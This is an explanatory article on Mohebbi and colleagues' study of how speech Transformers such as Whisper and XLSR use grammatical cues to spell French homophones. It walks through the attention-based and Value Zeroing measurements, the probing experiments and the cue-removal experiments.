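# Hosein Mohebbi's study of French homophones and context mixing in speech Transformers

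## French homophones as a test, and the two kinds of speech model

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. This sometimes requires context, because many words sound alike but are spelled differently. French is full of such homophones. For example, *livre* (book) and *livres* (books) are pronounced the same, so a transcriber needs the rest of the sentence to choose between them. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to find out where in a speech recognition model grammatical context comes in. They compared two designs. Encoder-only models have a network that turns audio into internal representations, and the grammatical evidence passes from word to word within those representations. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, also has a decoder that writes the text piece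 by piece, and most of the evidence comes from the text it has already written.

The paper appeared in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing, held that year in Singapore. It won an Outstanding Paper Award there, according to Tilburg University's *Outstanding Paper Award* page.

The study's first author, Hosein Mohebbi, was a doctoral student at the time. According to his CV, he started at Tilburg University in November 2021, supervised by his three future co-authors: Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg, and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam. His doctorate was part of InDeep, a Dutch research consortium on the interpretation of deep learning models for text and sound. InDeep's *PhD Students* page lists his subject as methods for tracing the flow of information through neural models of written and spoken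 language. He had worked on text models before speech, first in his master's work in Iran and then on Value Zeroing, the homophone study's main scoring method, which he and the same co-authors had published for text models earlier in 2023. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop he helps to organise, lists him as an AI researcher at Whispp and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam. Whispp is a Dutch start-up whose software turns whispered or impaired speech into a clear voice in real time, according to GSMA's *Giving More People a Voice* (2024).

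### From audio to text

A recording is a waveform, a long series of air pressure measurements. The models in the study use a few convolutional layers, which summarise short stretches of sound, to compress the waveform into a sequence of frames. Each frame is a vector that represents about 20 milliseconds of audio, so a word of ordinary length spans nearly twenty frames. At this stage, a frame encodes little beyond the sound in its own 20 milliseconds.

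The frames then go through a stack of Transformer layers, called an encoder. Each layer computes a new representation of every frame by combining its old representation with a weighted sum over all the frames in the sequence, which is called context mixing. After several layers, the frames for the word *livres* can contain information from elsewhere in the sentence.

An encoder-only model goes from there straight to text. Its output layer uses connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, a way to train and read out a transcription from frame-by-frame predictions. For every frame, the layer assigns a probability to each letter (or other unit of text) and to a "blank", which stands for no letter at all. To read out a transcription, one takes a label for each frame, merges immediate repeats and drops the blanks, so that the labels l, l, blank, e, s, s become *les*. Given the audio x, the probability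 of a sequence of labels a₁ … aₙ is a plain product over the frames:

p(a₁ … aₙ | x) = p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x) · … · p(aₙ | x)

Many label sequences collapse into the same text, and training raises the sum of the probabilities of all those that yield the correct one.

No factor in this product depends on any other label, which matters for homophones. When the model puts a silent *s* at the end of *livres*, the output layer has no access to the *les* it produced for earlier frames. Any evidence for the plural must already be in the frame to which the *s* belongs, and only the encoder can have put it there.

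An encoder-decoder model breaks the problem up differently. Its encoder also produces contextualised frames, but a second stack of Transformer layers, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The choice of each token depends on the audio and also on the prefix, meaning the tokens written so far:

p(y₁ … yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

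Each decoder layer gets these two kinds of information through two attention steps. Self-attention draws on the prefix, with later tokens masked out, and cross-attention draws on the last encoder layer's output frames.

When Whisper writes *livres*, the plural may have arrived in several ways. The encoder may have carried it from the frames of *les* to the frames of *livres*, where cross-attention collected it. Cross-attention may have taken it directly from the frames of *les*. Or self-attention may have taken it from the written word *les* in the prefix. An encoder-only model can only transfer information between frames, so if it uses the determiner to get the agreement right, it must mix it into the frames of the noun. That half of the paper's answer follows from the design, and experiments can add how deep in the network the mixing happens and whether a given measuring method detects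 it. Whisper's architecture allows all three routes, so the study could also discover which ones it uses.

### The five models

Mohebbi and colleagues used five existing models: three sizes of Whisper and two members of the wav2vec 2.0 family. The width in the table is the number of values in each vector.

| Model | Design | Layers | Width | Pre-training | Fine-tuning on French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
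| Whisper base | encoder-decoder | 6 | 512 | supervised, multilingual | no |
| Whisper small | encoder-decoder | 12 | 768 | supervised, multilingual | no |
| Whisper medium | encoder-decoder | 24 | 1,024 | supervised, multilingual | no |
| XLSR-53 | encoder-only with CTC | 24 | 1,024 | self-supervised, 56,000 hours in 53 languages | yes |
| XLSR-1 | encoder-only with CTC | 24 | 1,024 | self-supervised, 7,000 hours of French | yes |

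Whisper's developers trained it on audio paired with text to predict the next token in several tasks at once: transcribing speech in many languages, translating it into English, identifying the language and timing phrases. It processes audio in 30-second chunks, first converting each into a spectrogram, a record of the sound's energy in each frequency band over time.

The wav2vec 2.0 models first learn from audio without any text. During this pre-training, parts of the audio sequence are hidden, and the model learns to distinguish the correct sound unit for each gap from a set of wrong ones. The models are then fine-tuned with CTC on transcribed French speech.

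So the two families differ in much more than the presence of a decoder. Whisper medium is the closest match to the XLSR models, with an encoder of the same depth and width, but it too was trained on different data with a different objective, and it had no final round of training on French alone. These differences could explain part of any contrast in the results. Mohebbi and colleagues make a similar point in their limitations, where they call for work on other training objectives and on the separate effects of pre-training and fine-tuning.

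### What spoken French leaves out

Written French marks number almost everywhere. A plural noun usually takes an *s*, as does its adjective, and a third-person plural verb ends in *nt*. Most of these endings were once pronounced but are now silent. According to Mohebbi and colleagues, spoken French marks number only on determiners and pronouns, apart from a few irregular words.

The study's example is *Elle a perdu les livres*, "She lost the books". The singular *livre* and the plural *livres* are both pronounced /livʁ/, so a model given only the audio of that word could only guess which to write. The vowel in the determiner shows that the noun is plural, since *les* is pronounced /le/ and the singular *le* is pronounced /lə/. The study calls *livres* the target word, because its spelling is ambiguous, and *les* the cue word, because it resolves the ambiguity.

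Engineers had long known about this problem. Nemoto, Vasilescu and Adda-Decker (2008) compared speech recognisers' errors on frequent French homophones and near-homophones with the results of perceptual tests, and their long-term aim was to improve acoustic modelling of those words. But a better acoustic model of the word cannot distinguish a pair like *livre* and *livres*, because the information that separates them is in another word.

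This property makes the pair useful for interpretability research. A method that scores how much one word contributes to the representation of another will return numbers for any sentence, but usually nobody knows what those numbers should be. For this pair, we can form an expectation from grammar in advance. If a model has spelled *livres* correctly, and only the determiner could have indicated that spelling, then an accurate method should give the determiner a high score. Mohebbi and colleagues first used the test to check whether scores designed for text models also work on audio, then used those scores to compare the two designs of speech model.

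### How the test set came about

The recordings come from Common Voice, Mozilla's public corpus, whose French part is a collection of read speech (Mozilla Common Voice, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, 2026). Mohebbi and colleagues used only the test portion, 26 hours of transcribed French, because the training and validation portions had already been used to fine-tune the two wav2vec 2.0 models. This kept the test utterances out of those models' training data, but the models still had the advantage of being fine-tuned on the same kind of recording.

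To find suitable sentences, the researchers ran the transcriptions through SpaCy, a software library that produces dependency trees, which show how the words in a sentence depend on each other grammatically. They searched the trees for three templates. A determiner with its noun, as in *une vie* ("a life"), accounts for 720 of the final 1,000 utterances, and a subject pronoun with its verb, as in *on y trouve* ("one finds there"), accounts for 257. In the other 23, the verb must agree with a subject that is a full noun phrase, as in *les enfants se révoltent* ("the children rebel").

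A grammatical match does not guarantee a homophone, so further rules removed pairs that sound different. The researchers excluded a short list of irregular nouns, such as *œil* (eye, plural *yeux*), and all nouns ending in *al* or *ail*, because of plurals like *chevaux*, from *cheval* (horse). They kept only verbs in the present or imperfect, and excluded the "we" and plural "you" forms, whose endings sound different from the others. The remaining forms had to end in *e*, *es*, *e* and *ent* in the present, and in *ais*, *ais*, *ait* and *aient* in the imperfect. The researchers checked this using software with a dictionary of French inflections.

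*Trouver* (to find) passes the verb rule because *trouve*, *trouves* and *trouvent* all sound the same. *Finir* (to finish) fails, as it should, because the plural *finissent* ends in a consonant sound that the singular *finit* lacks. *Voir* (to see) also fails because its singular does not end in *e*, even though *voit* and *voient* are perfect homophones. The rule therefore excludes some usable verbs, but this does no harm.

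The exclusion rules are looser for nouns. *Œuf* (egg) is not on the list of exceptions, although its plural loses the final /f/ in speech and also changes its vowel. The published rules also don't exclude nouns like *temps* (time) or *voix* (voice), which are spelled the same in the singular and plural and so give the model no spelling to choose between. Such words are a small part of the French vocabulary, and some may have been included without much effect on averages over 1,000 utterances.

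As a last filter, Mohebbi and colleagues kept only the utterances in which all five models had transcribed both the cue word and the target word correctly.

### When the cue is not so clear

The argument for the test set depends on the cue being audible and being the only thing in the sentence that decides the spelling. Two of Mohebbi and colleagues' example sentences show that neither is always true.

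The pronouns *il* (he) and *ils* (they, masculine) are themselves homophones, both pronounced /il/, when the next word begins with a consonant. *Il trouve* and *ils trouvent* sound the same, so any clue to the number must come from elsewhere in the sentence. Before a vowel, the pronouns sound different because of liaison, the French habit of pronouncing a normally silent final consonant when a vowel follows. *Il ignore* is /iliɲɔʁ/ and *ils ignorent* is /ilziɲɔʁ/, with only the /z/ marking the plural.

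One of the printed examples has this form: *Chaque jour, leurs concurrents les voient sortir de pistes dont ils ignorent l'existence* (roughly, "Every day, their competitors see them emerge from tracks whose existence they know nothing about"). The cue is *ils* and the target is *ignorent*. *Leurs concurrents* sounds the same as the singular *leur concurrent*, and *voient* sounds the same as the singular *voit*. The /z/ of the liaison between *ils* and *ignorent*, near the end of the sentence, is therefore the only audible sign that there is more than one competitor.

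In French, a liaison consonant attaches to the syllable that follows it, so the /z/ opens the first syllable of *ignorent*. Depending on where the boundary between the two words falls, the target's frames may include the /z/. If they do, the target's own audio reveals whether it is singular or plural, which contradicts the premise of the test.

The other difficulty is that written French often repeats its number marking, so a decoder seldom depends on one word for it. By the time a decoder reaches *ignorent*, a correct prefix contains *leurs*, *concurrents*, *voient* and *ils*, all with plural spellings, but the study counts only *ils* as the cue. Mohebbi and colleagues call the cue words the sole indicators in the context, which is a fair description of *Elle a perdu les livres* but not of the sentence with *ignorent*.

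How far the trouble spreads is hard to say exactly, but it has limits. It concerns mainly the pronoun-verb template, about a quarter of the utterances, and not all of those: *on*, for example, always takes a singular verb and has no plural twin. With determiners and nouns the design is on much firmer ground, since *le*, *la* and *un* all differ audibly from *les* and *des*. (*Leur* and *leurs* are an exception before a consonant, as the competitors have shown.)

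The other sentence comes from the smallest template: *Peu après cette élimination, le club et Alexander se séparent à l'amiable*, or "Shortly after this elimination, the club and Alexander part on good terms". The marked cue for the verb is *le club*, which is singular, but the verb is plural because of *et Alexander*, which lies outside the cue. A model that relied on the marked cue alone would wrongly write *sépare*. The cue probably omits *et Alexander* because of how the sentence was parsed, since dependency trees commonly attach the first of two joined nouns to the verb as its subject and attach the second to the first.

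In a sentence like this, a model would be right to give *le club* little weight and *et* a great deal, but the study's measure would count this against it. The template has 23 utterances, presumably few with coordinated subjects, so this can hardly affect the averages. But the example is relevant to a limitation that Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge. They write that French homophones offer one cue word per target, and that studying several cues that support or contradict each other will require other phenomena. The existing test set already includes such a case in the sentence about the club and Alexander.

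It is reasonable to require all five models to be right, because there is no point asking how a model used the cue to find the correct spelling if it wrote *le livre* for *les livres*, and the models need to be compared on the same sentences. But this means the study cannot explain errors. When a recogniser writes a singular noun after a plural determiner, it may have failed to mix in the determiner, or it may have mixed it in but a stronger tendency overrode it, and correct transcriptions alone cannot show which happened. The filter probably also favours clear recordings and common words, since an utterance was removed if any of the five models, including the small Whisper base, got it wrong.

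A correct spelling also doesn't prove that a model used the cue. Many nouns are far more common in the singular than in the plural, so a model that ignored the determiner and always wrote the more common form would often be right. The published counts give the number of utterances for each template but don't separate singular from plural, so they don't show how many of the 1,000 utterances such a model would get right. Finding out whether a model used the cue requires looking inside it while it processes the sentence, or removing the cue and checking whether the model's confidence in the spelling falls.

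## How the contribution of one word to another is measured

Mohebbi and colleagues compared three scores that estimate how much one word contributes to the representation of another in each layer of a model. The scores are raw attention, Attention Norm and Value Zeroing, and they differ in how much of a Transformer layer they take into account.

### Inside one layer

A layer starts with a vector xᵢ for each position i, where a position is an audio frame in the encoder and a text token in the decoder. It multiplies each vector by trained matrices to get three new ones: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the values are the content that moves between positions. The attention weight of position j for position i is

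αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the number of values in a query. The weight is large when the query and the key point in similar directions, and the division makes all the weights for position i add up to 1.

Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. A head multiplies the value vectors by their weights, and a further matrix W brings the result back to the width of xᵢ. Writing uⱼ = vⱼW for the transformed value vector, the attention step gives

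zᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ uʰⱼ

where h runs over the heads. The xᵢ on the right is the residual connection, which copies the old representation forward so that attention only adds to it. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own result:

oᵢ = zᵢ + FFN(zᵢ)

These formulas omit a constant vector and the rescaling of vectors before each step. Only the attention step moves information between positions, but the feed-forward network can then amplify or suppress it.

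### Raw attention and Attention Norm

Raw attention uses the weights as they are. Since a spoken word covers many frames, the study averages over every pair of frames from the two words, and over the heads. If word i covers the set of frames I and word j covers the set J, the contribution of j to i is

S(i ← j) = (1 / |I||J|H) Σ αʰₙₘ

where the sum runs over the frames n in I, the frames m in J and all H heads.

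This score leaves out the vector that each weight multiplies, although a token's contribution depends on both. In an invented example with one head and two-value vectors, token A has an attention weight of 0.9 and the transformed value vector (0.1, 0), while token B has a weight of 0.1 and the vector (0, 3). Attention therefore adds (0.09, 0) from A and (0, 0.3) from B. A adds less than a third as much as B despite having nine times the weight.

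The same thing happens in BERT, Google's text model trained to fill in masked words. Earlier researchers had found that BERT puts large weights on punctuation and on the separator token that ends a passage, yet changing the separator's weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explained this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by running 992 Wikipedia sequences through the model. The separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so little information comes from it.

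Their remedy was to measure the length of the weighted vector, which gives Attention Norm:

S(i ← j) = (1 / |I||J|H) Σ ‖αʰₙₘ uʰₘ‖

In the invented example, A now scores 0.09 and B scores 0.3. Kobayashi and colleagues also used both scores to match German words with their English counterparts inside a translation model. At the best layer, the alignment error rate was 25.0 with Attention Norm and 29.8 with raw weights.

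In the original Attention Norm, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from all heads and take the length of the sum. In the speech version, Mohebbi and colleagues take the length of each head's vector and average the lengths. If one head adds (0.3, 0) and another adds (−0.3, 0), the two cancel out in the model, so the original score would be zero, but the speech version would be 0.3.

### Value Zeroing

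Attention Norm stops at the attention step. It leaves out the residual, which may be so large that the addition hardly matters, and it leaves out the feed-forward network. Value Zeroing uses the output of the whole layer. One runs the layer as usual, runs it again with word j's value vectors set to zero, and compares the outputs at word i:

S(i ← j) = (1 / |I|) Σ [1 − cos(oₙ, o′ₙ)]

Here oₙ is the normal output at frame n and o′ₙ is the output with word j zeroed. The term in square brackets is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

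Suppose the residual in the two-token example is (1, 0) and the feed-forward network adds nothing. The normal output is then (1.09, 0.3). Zeroing A changes the output to (1, 0.3), at a cosine distance of about 0.0003 from the normal output. Zeroing B changes it to (1.09, 0), at a distance of about 0.036. B's score is therefore more than a hundred times A's, compared with about three times under Attention Norm.

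This is partly because A's contribution points in the same direction as the residual, so it mostly changes the length of the output, while cosine distance depends only on direction. For small angles, the distance also grows with the square of the angle, which makes large contributions stand out. So a higher value from Value Zeroing than from Attention Norm doesn't by itself mean that the cue matters more, even if both methods rank the words in the same order.

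### From a recording to a cue contribution

Mohebbi taught these methods in August 2025 in the tutorial *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025) at Interspeech, a speech technology conference. Mohebbi's notebook for the tutorial, *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2025), provides code for raw attention and Value Zeroing, so readers can follow the computation in detail.

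The first task is to find out which frames belong to which word, since Common Voice does not include this information. Mohebbi and colleagues used the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that matches a recording to its transcription and returns the start and end time of each word. They converted each time t to a frame number f with

f = ⌈(t / T) × F⌉

where T is the total duration, F is the total number of frames, and the brackets mean rounding up. For the XLSR models, T and F are simply those of the recording. Whisper always pads the audio with silence to 30 seconds, so T is always 30 and F is always 1,500. A word that lasts from 1.00 to 1.37 seconds therefore covers frames 50 to 69. Anyone who used the real length of a four-second recording instead would place the start of the word at frame 375, deep in the silent padding. The average word in the test set lasts 369 milliseconds and covers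 19 frames.

The notebook's code includes the frames at both ends of a word, so two words with no pause between them can share a frame. The shared frame is a small part of an average word but a larger part of a short determiner or pronoun. Where the aligner places the boundary also determines whether the /z/ in *ils ignorent* counts as part of the cue or the target.

Next, the model processes the recording normally while the code stores the input and output of every layer. To measure the cue's effect in one layer, the code feeds the stored input back into that layer with the value vectors of the cue's frames set to zero. The queries and keys are unchanged, so the attention weights are too. The code then computes the cosine distance between the new and stored outputs for each of the target's frames, and averages these distances. Repeating this for every word in the sentence gives one average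 distance per word. Dividing each by their total gives shares that add up to 1, and the cue's share is the cue contribution.

The notebook's example is *On y trouve un aéroport* ("One finds an airport there"), where *on* is the cue and *trouve* is the target. The distances in this table are invented to show the arithmetic for one encoder layer.

| Word zeroed | On | y | trouve | un | aéroport | Total |
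|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at *trouve* (invented) | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Share | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The cue contribution is 0.30. With five words, an even split would give each word 0.20, so *on* contributes 1.5 times its even share. In a sentence of twenty words, the even share would be 0.05, and a contribution of 0.30 would be six times that.

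The effect of word length also depends on the method. Raw attention and Attention Norm average over the frames of the contributing word, so a long word gains no advantage from its length. Value Zeroing removes all of the word's frames at once, so it removes more for a long word like *aéroport* than for a short one like *on*. French cue words are mostly short, so this probably lowers their scores relative to those of longer words.

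Each score covers a single layer. If information from *on* reaches the frames of *y* in layer 5 and moves from there to *trouve* in layer 8, the layer 8 score counts it as a contribution from *y*. The cue's score can therefore be low in a layer even when the target receives the cue's information there through another word.

### Encoder, decoder and cross scores

An encoder-only model needs only the within-encoder score described above. Whisper also has a decoder with two attention steps, so Mohebbi and colleagues computed three scores for it.

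| Score | Value vectors set to zero | Output compared | Shares add up to 1 over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-encoder | the cue's audio frames, in an encoder layer | the target's audio frames | the words in the audio |
| Within-decoder | the cue's text token, in a decoder layer's self-attention | the decoder position that writes the target | the tokens in the prefix |
| Cross | the cue's audio frames, in a decoder layer's cross-attention | the decoder position that writes the target | the words in the audio |

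The cross score shows which stretch of audio the decoder draws on, but the information in that stretch may have come from elsewhere in the sentence, because cross-attention works on frames that have already passed through the whole encoder. For example, if the encoder has mixed the plural of *les* into the frames of *livres*, that information will count toward the cross score for *livres*.

### Where a user can go wrong

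The Value Zeroing formula in the homophone paper contains an error that would invalidate the results if implemented literally. It averages the cosine similarity, cos(oₙ, o′ₙ), which is highest when zeroing a word changes nothing. With the invented distances above, the similarities would be 0.994, 0.998, 0.992, 0.997 and 0.999. After normalisation, every word would have a share of about 0.20, and the words that matter most would have slightly lower shares than the rest. The notebook's text repeats the formula, but its code correctly computes cosine distance.

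Normalisation also makes it hard to compare the decoder's two sources. The notebook normalises the within-decoder and cross scores separately, so they are shares of different totals. For example, the distances in some layer might add up to 0.050 for the prefix tokens and 0.005 for the audio words. If the cue has a share of 0.40 in both, the written cue moves the target's representation by 0.020 and the spoken cue by 0.002, a tenfold difference that the equal shares don't show. The within-decoder total also includes the special markers at the start of Whisper's output, such as the language marker, which reduces the words' shares.

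Dividing by a common total avoids the problem. *Listening or Reading?* (2025), which used Value Zeroing on a speech translation model, computed the contributions of the speech, its transcription and the translation generated so far as parts of one total. The same should be possible for Whisper, because the notebook measures both kinds of distance on the output of the same decoder layer. It would only require adding up all the distances before dividing.

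A less obvious difficulty is that the decoder position that outputs a token takes the previous token as its input. When Whisper outputs *trouve*, the input at that position is *y*, and *on* is one position further back. The notebook labels each row of scores with the token output at that position and each column with an input token, and it includes the effect of a position on itself.

In *les livres*, the position that predicts *livres* is the one that takes *les* as input. If the study's own scores follow the notebook's indexing, which seems likely but is an inference, the cue contribution here includes the effect of *les* on its own position. That score can be high even if no information moves between words. The position also starts out as a representation of *les*, which the residual connection carries forward regardless of what attention adds. The score could therefore overstate how much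 attention transfers from the cue, and still miss plural information carried by the residual connection. Most of the test set consists of determiner-noun pairs, and in many of them the two words are adjacent.

Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest that this choice of indexing matters for cross-attention too. In their translation model, the early decoder layers attended mostly to the source word that matched the input token, and the later layers to the one that matched the output token. Their lowest error rate with Attention Norm was 25.0 when they matched source words to the input token and 41.4 when they used the output token. If Whisper's early decoder layers behave similarly, its cross scores for *livres* could be high on the audio of *les* simply because the position is still processing *les*.

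### The case for Value Zeroing

Mohebbi's main argument for the method is that an analysis should fit the architecture. In older recurrent networks, attention was a weighted average over the network's states, so it made sense to interpret the weights directly. In a Transformer, the weights are one component among several, and a score based on the whole layer's output also accounts for the others.

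He also objects to the more obvious approach of removing a word from a layer's input. Mohebbi explains in the notebook that this changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, so the measurement no longer reflects the pattern the model used. In the sentence about the competitors, *leurs*, *concurrents* and *voient* all mark the plural before *ignorent*, as does *ils*. If someone deleted *ils* and the model remained just as confident of the plural, *ils* might still have contributed to the original prediction, because the deletion may have shifted attention to the other plural words, which then made up for the loss. Value Zeroing keeps the weights fixed, so no such compensation can happen within the layer.

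This is a good reason to prefer zeroing for measuring what a layer mixes. Zeroing is still an artificial change, since a trained model will hardly ever produce a value vector of exactly zero, so it can have side effects.

Experiments on text models also support Value Zeroing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which introduced the method, found that its scores were more plausible than those of earlier methods, meaning that they better identified the words that should matter grammatically. The scores were also more faithful to what the model's decisions depend on, and they agreed better with probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a representation contains some information.

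These comparisons favour Value Zeroing over raw attention, but they can't show that Value Zeroing's scores are correct, because nobody has an independent measurement of how much one word contributes to another.

Even an accurate score would not show whether the model uses the information it has mixed in. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) make this point about Value Zeroing in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* and test it on BERT and GPT-2, an OpenAI text model that predicts the next word. They took Wikipedia biographies containing two to six cue words that reveal a person's gender, such as *actress* or *she*, and had the models predict the last pronoun. They computed Value Zeroing scores. They also replaced a cue's value vector with the one from a gender-swapped version of the text and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

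The two methods gave largely the same results. BERT relied most on the earliest cues and GPT-2 on the latest. The exception was GPT-2 with only two cues, where replacing the first changed the prediction more. Amirzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because the second cue was usually a surname, which doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person.

Replacing a value vector is more specific than zeroing it. Zeroing the vector for *les* removes information about its plural number, its sound and the noun likely to follow, and any of these could account for part of a high score. Replacing it with the vector for *le* would come closer to isolating number. For the French recordings, Mohebbi and colleagues instead checked the scores with probes for number and by silencing the cue.

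## Where the models picked up the grammatical cue

The XLSR models mix the grammatical cue into the target word in the middle layers of the encoder, while Whisper's decoder takes it mainly from the text already written. Mohebbi and colleagues concluded this from three experiments, in which they computed the cue's contribution in every layer, trained probes to tell singular targets from plural ones, and removed the cue from the input to see whether the models became less confident of the spelling.

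### Cue contribution by layer

For each model, the researchers averaged the cue contribution at each layer over the 1,000 utterances. They did the same for a copy of the model with random weights. The copy has the same architecture and processes the same recordings with the same word boundaries, but it has learned nothing about French. The shortness of French cue words, for instance, affects both versions, so it is unlikely to explain a large difference between them.

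In the random XLSR-53, the cue contribution is low and about the same in every layer. In the trained model, it rises in the middle of the network, most notably in layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. XLSR-1, which was pre-trained only on French, shows the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on multilingual pre-training. The location also fits a probing study that Mohebbi and colleagues cite, in which Gaofei Shen and others found some syntactic structure in pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 models, particularly in the middle layers.

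The plural can still be present in a later layer that has a low score, because the residual connection carries earlier information forward. Once layer 12 has mixed the number of *les* into the frames of *livres*, the mixing doesn't have to be repeated in layer 20.

In most layers of Whisper medium's encoder, the cue contribution is hardly higher than in the random copy. It rises slightly in layers 19 to 21 and again in layers 23 and 24, close to the end. In the decoder, by contrast, the cue contribution is prominent, and Mohebbi and colleagues attribute this mainly to self-attention on the prefix. Whisper base and Whisper small follow the same pattern.

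The paper illustrates this with the sentence *On y trouve un aéroport* in layer 10 of Whisper medium's decoder, where *on* contributes strongly to *trouve* and *un* to *aéroport*. The first pair is more convincing because *y* separates the two words, so the information must have moved from one position to another. *Un* and *aéroport* are adjacent, so their high score may partly be the effect of a decoder position on itself.

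The random copy doesn't fully guard against this problem. An untrained decoder spreads its attention almost evenly over the prefix, so a position's own input gets about as much weight as any other token. If training makes the decoder attend more to the current input, that will also raise the score for *les* in *les livres* above the random level. Separate averages for adjacent and non-adjacent pairs would show how much this matters.

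Value Zeroing and Attention Norm largely agree in all these comparisons, though Value Zeroing gives the cue a higher share in the trained decoder. Raw attention is nearly flat and distinguishes little. It did even worse on text, where *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that BERT's raw attention weights identified the cue words less well than random scores did. The agreement between the other two methods is reassuring, but both use the same attention weights and value vectors, so neither independently confirms the other.

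Mohebbi and colleagues conjecture that Whisper's decoder relies more on the written cue than the spoken one because text tokens are an easier source. This is plausible, since the written word *les* always enters the decoder as the same vector, while the spoken word is a run of frames that vary with the speaker and the recording. But the scores alone can't establish that the decoder relies more on the written cue, because the cross and within-decoder scores are shares of different totals. Testing the conjecture would require removing one source and leaving the other.

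### Probing for singular and plural

Before removing anything, the researchers checked whether the target's representation encodes its grammatical number. They extracted the representation from every layer, labelled it singular or plural, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the label. This simple probe computes a weighted sum of the values in a vector and converts it to a probability. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) makes the probe less likely to memorise individual examples. The researchers used three-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into three parts, training on two, testing on the third, and rotating until each part had served as the test set.

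They hypothesized that layers with a higher cue contribution would encode number more strongly. The residual connection leads to a slightly different prediction, because it carries earlier information forward. The cue contribution measures what a layer brings in, while a probe measures everything present after that layer, so probe accuracy should jump where the cue contribution peaks and then stay high.

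In the XLSR models, accuracy jumps in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, and Mohebbi and colleagues infer that the number information can then reach the final layer with little loss. Fine-tuning for speech recognition, which both XLSR models have had, may explain why it survives. In an earlier study they cite, Ankita Pasad and colleagues found that wav2vec 2.0 models move from acoustic to more linguistic information over the layers, then reverse this trend in the deepest layers unless they have been fine-tuned in this way.

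In Whisper's encoders, probe accuracy rises gradually through the layers. In Whisper medium, it jumps at layer 20, within the range of layers where the cue's contribution increases slightly. So even this small increase in the scores corresponds to a change in what a probe can decode from the frames.

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if 70% of the targets were singular, a classifier that always answered "singular" would be right 70% of the time. Mohebbi and colleagues also trained probes on the random copies to measure how accurate a classifier can be using only the balance of the labels and the sound of the word itself. The sound could sometimes reveal whether a word is singular or plural, for example when the /z/ of *ils ignorent* falls within the verb's frames. But that information is in the audio from the start, so it is a poor explanation for a jump in accuracy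 at layer 10.

The decoder probes reach an accuracy close to 1, but this is not strong evidence that the decoder resolves the number, because probes on randomly initialised decoders, which can't resolve it, also score very high. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the classifier recognises the word instead. In text, *livre* and *livres* are different tokens or sequences of tokens, and each token enters the decoder as its own fixed vector. Random layers distort this vector but don't erase it, so the classifier can still learn which vectors belong to plurals.

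Moving the probe back one position wouldn't help much, because the position that outputs *livres* usually takes the determiner as input, and *les* marks the number just as directly.

The encoder has no such access to spelling. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) has the same imbalance in its probes of Whisper small on English verb + *up* phrases. Its encoder representation of *up* is an average over the frames of the spoken word and comes from the audio alone. Its decoder representation comes from the position of the written token *up*, with the correct transcript as the decoder's input. Set-ups like this allow comparisons between encoder layers, but higher accuracy in the decoder doesn't show that the decoder did more of the processing.

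The experiments on BERT avoided the problem because the researchers replaced the target word with a mask token, so anything the probe learned about number at that position had to come from the context. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* measured compression, which is how much a probe's predictions shorten a code for the labels. A probe that only guesses scores 1. In a version of BERT fine-tuned for grammatical agreement, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and Value Zeroing gave the cue a higher score in the same two layers.

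Across all layers of the pre-trained BERT, the rank correlation between compression and the cue's score was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for Attention Norm and 0.10 for raw attention. These figures are rough because the model has only twelve layers. For the speech models, Mohebbi and colleagues compared the positions of the peaks and did not report this correlation.

In the speech probes, the gap between Whisper's encoder and decoder narrows as the model gets larger, which complicates the contrast between the two designs. The decoder probes are already near the maximum, so the encoder probes must be improving, which means that larger encoders make grammatical number easier to read from the audio frames. Whisper medium's encoder therefore contains some grammatical context, even though its layer scores are low. The probes show only that this information is available, not whether the decoder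 uses it.

### Removing the cue

The last experiment measured the effect on the transcription itself. For a target word y and an input e, the drop in confidence is

drop = p(y | e) − p(y | e without the cue)

If a model gives *livres* a probability of 0.95 with the cue and 0.40 without it, the drop is 0.55. For the XLSR models, the researchers silenced the cue word in the recording. For Whisper, they silenced the cue in the audio, replaced it with an unknown token in the prefix (which they call blanking), or did both.

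| Model family | What the researchers removed | Where the cue remains | Confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR | spoken cue | nowhere | falls substantially |
| Whisper | spoken cue | in the prefix | hardly changes |
| Whisper | written cue | in the audio | falls substantially |
| Whisper | both | nowhere | falls substantially |

As a control, they also silenced the target word. This should lower any model's confidence, because it removes most of the evidence for which word the speaker said. The control also helps interpret Whisper's lack of response to a silenced cue. If Whisper's confidence falls when the target is silenced but not when the cue is, then the decoder does depend on the audio, but not on the part containing the cue. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that the decoder uses self-attention for the cues in the prefix and cross-attention for the encoded audio.

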